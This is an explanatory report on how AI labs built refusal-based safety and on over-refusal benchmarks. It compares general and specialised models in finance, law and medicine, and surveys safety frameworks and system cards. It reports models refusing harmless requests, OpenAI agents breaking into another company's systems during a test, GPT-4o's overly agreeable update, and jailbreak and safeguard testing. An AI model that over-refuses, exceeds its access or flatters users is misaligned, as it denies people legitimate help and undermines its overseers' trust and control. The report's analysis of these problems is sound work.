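| Judges by wording, catching 9 in 10 dangerous questions and wrongly refusing 1 in 10 harmless ones | 1 | 99 |
| Answers only the 400 nurses who come through a hospital login | 0 | 590 |

Even when the assistant judges questions by their wording, 99 of its 108 refusals are mistakes. Dangerous questions are so rare that a small error rate on harmless ones produces more wrongful refusals than correct ones. It is also generous to assume that the assistant catches 9 in 10 dangerous questions. If a person planning an overdose types exactly what a nurse would type, the assistant can only refuse both or answer both.

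Refusing everyone could still be the right policy. If one answer in ten to the dangerous group led to a death, many people would accept 990 refusals to prevent it. But some of the people refused may be parents whose child has just swallowed tablets, and anyone determined to find the number may get it elsewhere. The right policy depends on who is asking and what they do next, so the lab can't settle it by improving the model's refusals. The hospital login helps because it supplies some of that information.

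The table also leaves out accuracy. An assistant that judges by wording would answer 891 harmless questions. If it gave the wrong threshold in 5% of those answers, it would misinform about 45 people, more than the number of dangerous users the policy was meant to stop.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers outside the labs soon began to measure how often models declined harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and found substantial "exaggerated safety" in several leading models. It attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, calling the questions "not meaningful", while another version answered them. Developers' instructions could change this behaviour, but not consistently enough to guarantee that a model would refuse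 unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones.

*OR-Bench* (2024) added an automated way to generate such prompts in large numbers. One of its examples, taken from OpenAI, is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Models have since improved much on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) found that current models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. The low XSTest scores therefore show that models now rarely refuse questions like the one about the balloon, but they are weaker evidence of how models handle requests that look more convincingly dangerous.

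Some of the remaining over-refusal comes from filters. On the hard version of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and retraining the model would not remove that share.

Specialists can fare much worse than these averages suggest. *RefusalBench*, published in May 2026, tested models on biology research prompts at three levels of risk. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Some prompts concerned research that could also help someone do harm, so many of these refusals may have been justified. But three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of those and 51.9% of the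 borderline ones, so its refusals did not track the risk.

### Alignment research or commerce?

The method behind refusal training came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback for simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT, hoping to find methods that would also work on much more capable systems. Anthropic gave a similar reason for *Constitutional AI*. The company had no product on general sale when it published either of its 2022 papers.

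The staff overlapped too. The credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* list 14 people under the heading "Refusals". Five of them had co-written the InstructGPT paper, including Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, who had led that team. The credits don't show how much time each person spent on refusals.

Yet the researchers had customers in mind. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers and judged it mainly by whether people preferred its answers. They argued that improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers brought. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable". These remarks help explain why companies quickly put the research into products, though they don't show that it was commercial in origin.

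The content of the rules is better evidence of commercial motives. In *'I can't answer that'*, Kopytoff (2023) reported on ChatGPT guidelines that OpenAI had just made public. The guidelines dated from July 2022, several months before OpenAI ended its use-case review, and OpenAI had updated them in December after seeing how people used the chatbot. ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for content that promoted hate or glorified violence. On subjects such as racism, it was to describe other people's viewpoints without judging any group as good or bad. Kopytoff described a race for a potentially lucrative market in which chatbots' missteps had become a public relations problem, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that his wife didn't love him. A company selling one assistant to people of every political opinion has an obvious reason to keep it out of arguments about abortion,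 whatever its researchers think about superhuman AI.

There is a strong case that refusal training originated in research, and labs would probably have developed it even if they had planned to sell only specialised tools. But researchers at Anthropic regarded blanket refusal as a fault to correct, and those at OpenAI saw that harm depended on context. Refusal became the main safeguard because companies released general assistants to millions of people they knew nothing about. The decision to release them was largely commercial, although OpenAI also said it released models to learn from their use.

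## 2023–2024: General models compete with specialised ones

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the financial data company Bloomberg published a language model trained for finance. GPT-4 soon beat it on most of the tests researchers gave both models. If large general models were better than specialised ones, a lab with no interest in profit might also have built a general model, and commercial pressure would explain less of what the labs did.

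### What one model for every market saves

Most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The final training run used 512 chips for about 53 days and produced a model for one industry. A company that trains a general model pays for training once and can then sell to every industry. Each field it enters with a separate product adds costs for data, tests with the field's users, sales staff and support.

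Suppose a lab wants customers in 20 fields. In this invented example, a large general model costs $100 million to train and a smaller specialised one costs $25 million. Building, testing and supporting a product for one field costs another $8 million.

| Strategy | Training | Work on each field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general assistant for everybody | $100m | None | $100m |
| One general model, with a tested product for each field | $100m | 20 × $8m | $260m |
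| A separate model and tested product for each field | 20 × $25m | 20 × $8m | $660m |

Sharing one model saves $400 million without cutting any testing. Dropping the field products saves another $160 million but reduces domain-specific assurance.

A tested product could still be profitable. If it cost $8 million and hospitals would pay an extra $12 million for it, the lab would gain $4 million. But if the same engineers could spend that $8 million improving the general model, and this brought in an extra $1 million from each of the 20 fields, the lab would gain $12 million. A lab with too few engineers to do both would improve the model. It could also charge a specialist vendor for using the model and let the vendor pay for the tests.

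### Bloomberg's finance model against GPT-4

Bloomberg had reason to expect a specialised model to do better. It had collected financial documents for forty years, and language can have a different meaning in finance. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a headline announcing that a company will cut 10,000 jobs, which sounds like bad news but may please investors. They trained their model on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks, including one with more than three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but they did not test GPT-4.

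Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial questions in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). Bloomberg had used five of the same sets, so they copied BloombergGPT's scores on those from Bloomberg's paper. They also compared GPT-4 with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for that task |
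|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| The same, towards a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 76 | 43 | 61 |

The scores are out of 100. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows use a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

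GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons, but Li and colleagues thought its larger size might be the reason. The results therefore show only that a much larger model can make up for a lack of financial training, not that such training is useless. The reason hardly mattered to someone choosing a model in 2023, because GPT-4 was available and nobody had to pay for a finance version.

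Two of the small models beat GPT-4 by a wide margin, which complicates the result, but they were brittle. The program that scored 83 at finding names had learned from similar financial agreements, and the same method scored 17 after training on general text. Human experts scored 89% on the calculation questions, well ahead of every model.

### Medical exams

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by further training its general model PaLM 2 on medicine. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that it scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The first Med-PaLM had scored 67.2%.

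Six months later, a team mostly from Microsoft, OpenAI's commercial partner, showed that GPT-4 could do better without any extra medical training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used a method they called Medprompt:

1. For each exam question, software finds similar questions in a training set and gives them to GPT-4 as worked examples.
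2. The examples include step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, where Google had used reasoning written by clinicians.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times with the choices in a different order, and the software combines the results.

GPT-4 scored above 90% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, with an error rate 27% lower than the best specialised results, or about 46 fewer mistakes. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they had not just tuned the method to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. Only the method's worked examples were medical, so the team could also try it on exams in law, accounting and nursing.

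The exam results were good evidence that a general model could learn as much medicine as a specialised one. They were much weaker evidence about safety, because an exam question provides the relevant facts and four possible answers. It doesn't test whether a model would notice that a nurse had entered a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), still described medicine as a field where general models need more adaptation to be useful in practice.

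Google had also tested Med-PaLM 2 on more than exam questions. Physicians compared answers to 1,066 medical questions from consumers and preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine measures. Singhal and colleagues also wrote 240 questions intended to expose the model's limits. They did not test it with patients, and they wrote that its value in real-world settings needed further study.

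### Harvey's custom model and what followed

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, first tried adapting OpenAI's models through the public API and having them search case law before answering. Neither method worked well enough for finding precedents that support an argument, so Harvey and OpenAI built a custom model together. According to an undated account by OpenAI, they added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (pieces of words) of data, eventually covering all US case law. Lawyers at ten large firms then compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time.

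The account doesn't give the number of questions. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said the lawyers usually preferred answers because they were longer and more complete, so the 97% preference rate is a poor guide to accuracy, though OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses.

Harvey had made its name by building highly customised models for individual firms, but it soon had to consider the cost of specialisation. LawNext (2024) reported that by May 2024 Harvey was also building models to sell to many customers. In Harvey's own tests that year, its models still beat the leading general ones on BigLaw Bench, a legal benchmark it had created.

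The advantage had disappeared by May 2025, when Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google to its product. By then, seven models running inside Harvey's software outperformed the system it had originally tested (Harvey, 2025). *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2026) reports that general models' scores on the benchmark rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation. Harvey's 2025 announcement doesn't mention the custom case-law model, so it's unclear whether any lawyers were still using it.

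In August 2026, Harvey returned to specialised training with Tenet, a research preview. It built Tenet by training Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs, using some 150 chips for two months. In each job, the model read a client's files and drafted documents, and another AI model graded them against a list of criteria. Harvey reported that Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's main benchmark for long legal jobs, a rise of 9 percentage points. This implies that the completion rate went from roughly 10% to 19%, so Tenet still failed at least one criterion on about four tasks in five.

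Tenet came first on Harvey's contract benchmark, but it beat Kimi K3 by only 2 points, equivalent to one of the test's 50 tasks. The two models did about equally well on tests of legal knowledge, so Tenet's training seems to have improved its ability to carry out long jobs rather than its knowledge of law.

Cost was another reason to train Tenet. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey pays a potential rival whenever it uses a lab's model for a customer, and owning a model turns that variable cost into a fixed one. Specialisation became attractive again once Harvey had enough customers to spread that fixed cost over.

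### Google keeps a medical line

Google continued its medical research while it built Gemini, and has released MedGemma, a family of medical models that developers can download and adapt. According to Google Research's *MedGemma*, one version scored 87.7% on MedQA, within 3 points of the general model DeepSeek R1, at about a tenth of the running cost. A specialised model can therefore be worth using even if it scores slightly lower. On 3 December 2026, Google launched MedGemma 2, which it trained to read health records and medical literature (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*).

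Google has also compared a specialised health agent directly with Gemini. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which the agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks. However, 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

A clinical study of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms, is the closest this line of work comes to domain-specific assurance. According to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), Google and a Boston hospital ran the study from April to November 2025, and *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. Patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctors received the transcript with a list of possible diagnoses.

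*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes the safeguards. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, as the hospital's ethics rules required, and anyone with a mental health complaint, because they had not validated AMIE for psychiatry. Clinic staff had already checked that nobody needed emergency care. A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or seriously distressed. After ten patients, the team paused to review the transcripts.

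Of 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it and 98 also saw their doctor. The supervisors never had to stop a chat on safety grounds. Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisors corrected or added to AMIE's statements in three chats, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six. In one, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

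AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, and its top choice was right for 55. Doctors who compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which, found no significant difference in safety but rated the human plans as more practical and cost-effective. The accuracy figures are less reliable because, for 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis and the doctors who made it may have already read AMIE's suggestions.

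A hundred chats without a safety stop is encouraging, but it can't rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The study also had no comparison group. Google is running a larger randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

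Google studied a medical use carefully while selling a general assistant, so it is a counterexample to the strongest version of the displacement claim. But the study did not put a tested product on the market, and in August 2026 Google wrote that AMIE "remains a research system". Someone who asks Gemini about a symptom is using a different product, with no physician watching the conversation.

### Better technology or better business?

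Google's AMIE used Gemini 2.5 with no extra medical training, adapting it through instructions and a structured interview. Harvey put general models inside software for lawyers. The technical superiority of general models can explain why both companies started from them, but not why labs sold an assistant with no stated use, because a general model also works well inside a product with a stated use.

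The order of events also counts against a purely technical explanation. OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 for almost any task in 2020, and it excluded medical advice instead of building a medical version. But it had some technical reason to sell a general product, because GPT-3 reportedly matched specialised systems at many other tasks.

Technology and commerce are also hard to separate because GPT-4's technical lead may itself have resulted from a business strategy. GPT-4 probably beat BloombergGPT partly because it was bigger, and a company can more easily justify an expensive model if it expects to sell it in many markets.

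Revenue by product would help to separate these explanations. If labs expected more money from one assistant than from products for hospitals and law firms, and chose the assistant even where a specialised product worked better, commerce would be the likelier explanation. Specialised products can still bring in substantial revenue. The Next Web put Harvey's annualised revenue at more than $350 million in 2026, though that figure doesn't measure profit. Executives' statements from before a product decision would also help, particularly if they discussed a medical or legal product that the lab then declined to build.

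Commercial pressure could also weaken safety assurance by leaving less time for it. Harvey found that better general models "dramatically" reduced the effort of adding new models to its product, and it now sends each task to whichever model does it best. Labs that sell to such a customer can lose business as soon as a rival releases a better model. Showing that this pressure shortened safety testing would require knowing how long testers had each model and whether a competitor's launch brought its release forward. OpenAI predicted in 2022 that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, so tests could become less thorough even if the testing period stayed the same.

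The AMIE study shows that clinical testing is poorly suited to the pace of model releases. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality, but a company selling the system would have had to check this. By February 2026, Harvey was reporting results for Gemini 3, eight months before *The Lancet* published the findings on Gemini 2.5. A lab that waited for such a study before each release would always be selling an outdated model, unless it could retest a new model much faster than it had tested the first.

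## 2023–2026: Where the labs' published safety work went

Labs don't publish their safety budgets by topic, but anyone can count their papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. By its count, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

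### Counting papers

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites. They then kept papers with at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias" and "testing", and used an OpenAI model to identify which of these were about safety or reliability.

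The model also put each of the 1,178 papers into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, agents, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers), policy, and privacy and security. Company research concentrated on testing and alignment, and both grew quickly.

The 4% and 6% come from a separate keyword search of all the papers, including those that had nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among institutions according to its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. On this basis there were 1,527 company papers and 3,578 academic ones. Five of the search's eight areas show how the two groups differed:

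| Area | Company papers | Share | Academic papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasive, addictive or flattering behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Universities published on medicine at about two and a half times the companies' rate. If the companies had matched that rate, they would have published about 23 medical papers instead of 9. Companies published on accuracy at twice the academic rate, so they did study wrong answers, but they published much less about the places where people rely on those answers.

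### How much the count can bear

The search keywords were narrow. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it mentioned only patients, doctors and diagnosis. None of the eight areas covered legal advice. The search also picked up a lot of research that wasn't about safety. Only 26% of the medical papers, or about 16 from both groups together, were safety papers, so published work on medical safety looks even scarcer.

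Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, so a lab could have tested medical answers for every model it released without adding a paper to the count.

The numbers are also small. A gap as large as the one for medicine would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, if the adjusted counts are treated as whole papers. But there are ordinary reasons for the gap, such as that Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington run hospitals and none of the five companies does. The company figures are also weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers and Microsoft for 369, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. At the companies' average rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have published less than one medical paper in five years.

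Only 6% of university papers dealt with these areas, even though universities don't sell assistants. This is the hardest result to explain by commercial pressure. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, about a sixth compared with an eighth at universities.

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the findings, overstates them. It reports that 96% of the companies' safety output deals only with concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. But the remaining 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, so the 96% is mostly research that isn't about safety.

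Up to early 2025, leading AI companies published little on how their models perform in medicine or finance, and universities published only somewhat more.

### Commerce and fear of catastrophe

Strauss, Moure and colleagues used the same papers in the peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026). They blamed commercial imperatives and concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) for the companies' declining attention to problems that arise in use.

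The commercial argument is that a company has little reason to look for or publish evidence that its product harms people, because such findings could put off customers, attract regulators and help someone suing the company. The argument about existential risk is that if researchers think the main threat is a very capable model acting on its own, it makes sense for them to study the model by itself in a laboratory, and how a clinic uses it seems secondary.

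Counting papers can't separate these causes, because either would lead to plenty of alignment research and little about hospitals. The count also misses unpublished research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited reporting that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons.

The disagreement over one incident shows how hard it is to identify a lab's motive. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model agree with users far too readily. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI's own review found that the company had trusted favorable user trials over the doubts of expert testers. OpenAI had no pre-release test for this behavior, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the update an honest technical mistake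 by a company that cared more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. The AI Disclosures Project replied that even if Lambert was right, competition for market share explained why OpenAI had released the update so quickly. Both accounts could be true even if OpenAI never chose general research over research on particular uses.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

The labs' interest in catastrophe led to policies as well as papers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frontier safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. The lab names a few ways a model could contribute to a disaster, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It describes levels of ability that would make such a disaster more likely (Google DeepMind calls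 them "critical capability levels"), tests new models against them, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches one.

OpenAI's two main capability ratings are High and Critical. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them before OpenAI develops it further, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored its work for signs of misbehaviour, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI then released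 the model to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is rated Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for the ability to improve AI itself.

Under Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

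### Inside a biology test

These judgements take expertise. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 included exercises with human participants and automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells would still package their genetic material. For its successor, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people with relevant training spend up to 16 hours on a hard research problem with the model's help, and graders marked their reports. One problem concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

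Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that matching the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the newer model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and wrongly treated small variations on existing work as new ideas.

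Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but objected that Anthropic had not specified what result would have reached that threshold, and he described such judgements as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". This is a serious weakness, and a dosing trial would share it if its error rate were not fixed in advance, because the sponsor could judge almost any result acceptable.

Outside groups test the safeguards as well as the model's abilities. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio compared several versions of one model, including one without any biological safeguards and one with everything a customer would get. Comparing them shows which layer of protection is stopping harmful requests. SecureBio found that an early version with the separate filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, a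 gap in the model's own training that the filters had hidden. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every such request.

Cyber tests need less human judgement, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on finding and exploiting software flaws, including flaws in Firefox 147. OpenAI measures how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. An attacker tries repeatedly, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Even a model with a 99% chance of withstanding each attempt has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

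### Why weapons came before medicine

In a biology test, the lab specifies a user, a task and a level of help, then measures whether the model provides that help. Much of the same design would work for a medical trial, with a ward pharmacist as the user and a digoxin dose as the task. The labs could therefore recruit specialists and study one field closely while selling a product for every field, and they did this first for weapons.

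The founders' worries about catastrophe explain that choice much better than a search for revenue does. A hospital might pay more for an assistant with good evidence on dosing, but few buyers choose a model because it won't help make a nerve agent. The resulting safeguards can even reduce sales. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber filters would keep blocking some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution".

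But the business needed the tests too. Anthropic sells the model as Fable to everyone and as Mythos, with fewer restrictions, to organisations it has vetted. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards made it possible to offer the model "to all users". Here generality did push safety work toward broad refusals. Because it sold to everyone, Anthropic had to plan for the most dangerous possible customer, and much of its answer was to refuse dangerous requests whoever made them.

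With Mythos, Anthropic has also revived something like the use-case review that OpenAI gave up in 2022. Biomedical and cybersecurity organisations apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic decides which to admit.

Practical considerations also favoured testing for weapons risks. Labs run these tests on the model itself, so one set of results applies to every product built on it. The tests can also fit between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public launch, whereas Google's trial of AMIE took months because it needed real patients with appointments. A lab can hope that hospitals or specialist vendors will test medical uses, but outsiders can test a model with its safeguards removed only if the lab gives them access.

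A lab can still study medicine despite this, but a safety team a month from a release would find a biology test easier to finish.

### What fills a system card

OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, from March 2023, covered twelve kinds of risk, including hallucinations, harmful content, weapons, cybersecurity and overreliance. None of the twelve was defined by a field of use, such as medicine or law. Two concerned what the model might do on its own or in combination with other systems.

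The cards have since grown much longer. One for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had reached 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Two cards from September 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, show how the space is now divided among topics. The count below assigns each section to one topic and measures its length in pages from where it starts to where the next section starts. It covers Anthropic's card from the introduction to the appendix, and the 67 pages of OpenAI's card before the Preparedness assessment, the chapter on catastrophic risks that begins on page 71.

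| Topic | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks | 45 | Outside the count |
| Alignment and the behaviour of agents | 62 | 53 |
| Refusals and harmful content | 18 | 8 |
| Medical and legal reliability | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else | 68 | 4 |
| Total | 195 | 67 |

One of Anthropic's two pages is on health and the other is on law, and both of OpenAI's are on health. Neither company gave finance a heading in the pages counted, though Anthropic's broader tests of professional work may include some finance. Counting Anthropic's tests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders as medical, and including its page on factual errors, would raise the total only to 7 pages of 195.

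Counting pages gives more weight to tests that need long explanations than to tests like HealthBench, which both companies use to assess medical answers and whose score may fit on one line. But writing style can't explain a difference as large as 2 pages versus 62.

By 2026, refusals took up much less of either card than alignment and agents did, so the table doesn't fit the idea that refusals took over the labs' safety work. The labs had good reason to worry about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. Labs also want to sell agents for every kind of office work, so they again have both commercial and safety reasons to work on this problem.

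Refusal work had also become more precise. OpenAI now tests GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations based on real use, including ones where no single message reveals a plan to hurt someone but the conversation as a whole does. It reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But there is still a trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model the company compared, but also refused malicious requests least often.

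The two companies also classify medical tests differently. Anthropic reports its health and legal results under "Capabilities", alongside coding and mathematics, while OpenAI puts health in a separate section between jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 has three pages on health, and its October update on two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a further test called MentalHealthBench. Someone who counted safety tests by each company's own labels would include OpenAI's medical tests but conclude that Anthropic did no medical safety testing.

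Anthropic has shown that it can write a detailed safety argument when it wants to. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company used eight numbered claims to argue that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then listed the ways it could be wrong. Engineers make similar arguments for aircraft and medical devices. Anthropic's argument concerns a threat that could come from any use of the model, so the company didn't have to specify a use.

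### People and money

Labs publish figures on safety staff and budgets much less often than test results. OpenAI has disclosed that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried to provoke failures in GPT-4o before its release in 2024. It also published a list of the people who worked on GPT-4's refusals.

The best-known pledge of safety resources was also aimed at catastrophic risk. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that would work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI made no comparable public pledge for safety work in medicine or law that year.

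## How medical AI vendors establish that a product is safe to use

The September 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI each covered health in only a page or two. Companies that sell AI only for medicine publish much more about how they test it, which suggests how much assurance to expect once a product has a stated use. But most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and the two main outside comparisons of their products with general assistants had opposite results.

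### Four products and what could go wrong

The errors in this table are invented examples.

| Product | Stated use | A dangerous error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic AI's Polaris | Phoning patients about routine, non-diagnostic matters | Telling a heart patient that sudden weight gain can wait | Another model in the system, or nobody |
| Abridge | Drafting a doctor's note from a recorded visit | Writing "no drug allergies" when nobody asked | The doctor who signs the note |
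| OpenEvidence | Answering doctors' clinical questions, with references | Giving the wrong dose beside a respectable citation | The doctor, by opening the reference |
| UpDoc | Managing adults' insulin under a doctor's instructions | Recording a blood sugar of 80 as 180 | The patient, or a limit the doctor has set |

A product needs stronger evidence when no professional checks its output before it reaches the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency thinks risk generally rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous, and as wrong outputs have more serious consequences.

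### 300,000 practice calls

Hippocratic AI's first technical paper, *Polaris* (2024), describes a system limited to "low risk non-diagnostic tasks" such as reviewing a patient's medicines or checking on someone with heart failure after a hospital stay. One language model talks to the patient while others run specific checks, such as whether a painkiller is safe for someone with kidney disease. The company trained the system partly on conversations between nurses and actors playing patients.

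Clinicians then tested Polaris by talking to it before it spoke to real patients. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Hippocratic's own account, describe three tiers:

1. In 306,965 interactions, 6,527 licensed US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. Hippocratic's own nurses reviewed the flags and graded how serious each problem was.
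3. Independent physicians ruled on the complex cases.

Over four versions of the system, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice that risked minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and the company reported that no advice from the final version risked severe harm or death.

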